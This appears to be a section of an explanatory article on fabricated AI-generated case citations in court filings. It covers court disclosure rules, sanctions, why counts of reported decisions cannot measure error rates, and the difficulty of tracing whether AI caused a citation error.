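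Some courts ask for a statement about AI use in the filing itself. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the federal district court in Nebraska has required a certificate in each brief since December 2024. The certificate must state either that nobody used generative AI to draft the document or that a human signatory verified all the generated text, including every citation.

Lawyers must also correct their mistakes and be honest about them. The California guidance requires lawyers to correct false statements to the court, however they arose. A federal judge in Los Angeles treated one attorney's repeated failure to disclose AI use as bad faith, imposed $2,500 in sanctions and required a declaration in every case the attorney appears in, according to *Attempts To Hide AI Use Show Bad Faith, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026).

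These rules limit how much good test results can reduce checking. The American Bar Association's guidance allows lighter verification when earlier testing supports it, which can make sense for sorting documents or preparing an internal summary. But a California lawyer filing a brief must still read every case it cites, however well the tool has performed.

### Why the number of cases is not a failure rate

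The database contains more than 2,000 decisions, enough to show that the problem is common and to identify kinds of error worth testing for. Liu and colleagues, for example, drew on real filings for their experiment on cases invented by chatbots. But the database does not count correct filings, so nobody can use it to calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain errors.

It cannot reliably show whether tools are improving either. In this invented example, the number of decisions quadruples even though the error rate halves.

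| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Share with an invented case | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with an invented case | 200 | 400 |
| Share of those that a court mentions in a written decision | 25% | 50% |
| Decisions recorded | 50 | 200 |

Certificates like Nebraska's could help researchers estimate the missing denominator by letting them count the briefs in which lawyers disclosed using AI. The count would be too low if some lawyers hid their use.

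### Errors that nobody reports

An error enters the record only if someone notices it, often an opponent. Opposing lawyers raised the errors in the State Farm case, *Leiske*, and *Del Biaggio*. They have good reason to look, since exposing a false citation weakens the other side's argument. A federal judge in New York also ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

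Opposing lawyers and judges can miss errors too. In *Noland*, the other side's lawyers seemed unaware of the fabrications until the court raised them, which was one reason the court refused to award them any money. In a separate insurance case against State Farm, false AI-generated authorities from the plaintiff's side at first misled the retired judge handling part of the dispute, according to Law360's *Jacquelyn Jackie Lacey v. State Farm General Insurance Company et al*.

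Even an error that someone catches may leave no public trace. A lawyer may quietly withdraw the brief, or the judge may ignore the bad citation and decide the case on other grounds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025) points out that many hallucinations go unmentioned in decisions, and that most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings seldom appear on Westlaw.

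The record is also more likely to include errors that are easy to prove, such as citations to non-existent cases, than misread or omitted cases. The invented Georgia memo, with its real Kansas case and correct conclusion, would probably never appear in such a database.

Penalties are a poor guide to how serious an error was. The San Diego judge was "deeply troubled" by the conduct of the large firm's lawyers but imposed no sanction on the firm because the other side had not followed certain procedural rules. The fine in *Hill* was only $1.01 more than the one in the State Farm case, but the two fell on opposite sides of the $1,000 line. A study that counted only sanctions, or only notices to the State Bar, would miss some serious failures.

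### What rulings leave out about the tool

Judges need to decide whether a lawyer met a duty, which seldom requires finding out how the software failed. Legal AI Governance's entry for *Prososki* lists the AI tool as "unspecified". Even basic facts about the lawyers can be hard to find. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society who studied who files such documents had to look up the size of each firm elsewhere, and sometimes guessed that a lawyer worked alone.

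The State Farm case is unusual because the lawyer named the platform, Irys, and explained what she thought it did. It is still unclear from the public accounts why Irys produced false citations, and only its logs could show whether it had searched CourtListener at all. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Case Law Submitted in California Insurance Lawsuit* (2026) nevertheless classifies the system as having "malfunctioned".

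How often court rulings name a tool is not a valid way to rank products either, because a popular tool will appear more often than a rare one even if it makes fewer mistakes per document. Adding up counts from several databases would not help, because the databases overlap. For example, the State Farm case is in both the OECD's collection and the AI Incident Database.

### When nobody knows whether AI was involved

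In *State v. Smith* (322 Neb. 892), which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on December 4, 2026, a defence brief cited two non-existent cases. The lawyer who filed it admitted that they were not real and that she had not checked them properly, but could not explain how they got into the brief. She told the court that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of it.

The court removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations came from, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). It did not need to, because a lawyer has to verify citations whether or not AI produced them.

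The company Axis Intelligence still included the case in its tracker of 48 documented AI incidents. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but listed generative AI as the system involved. The tracker's published rules exclude judgments that do not establish the origin of false citations. Newsroom America could not determine whether a person or software made the mistake. It resembles the citation errors in the briefs, because the source was real and accurately summarized but did not support the claim.

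The lawyer's denial covers only the writing of one section, so the citations could still have come from an AI-assisted search or from a document that someone else had drafted with AI. They could also be an ordinary human mistake.

Earlier in the year, a justice of the same court asked the lawyer in *Prososki* whether he had used AI, and he said no. He later admitted that he had, and the court suspended him indefinitely while disciplinary proceedings continued, according to VinciWorks' *When AI lies*. A database would miss some AI failures if it accepted every denial, and would include some human ones if it attributed every invented case to AI. The accurate entry for *State v. Smith* is therefore "origin unknown".
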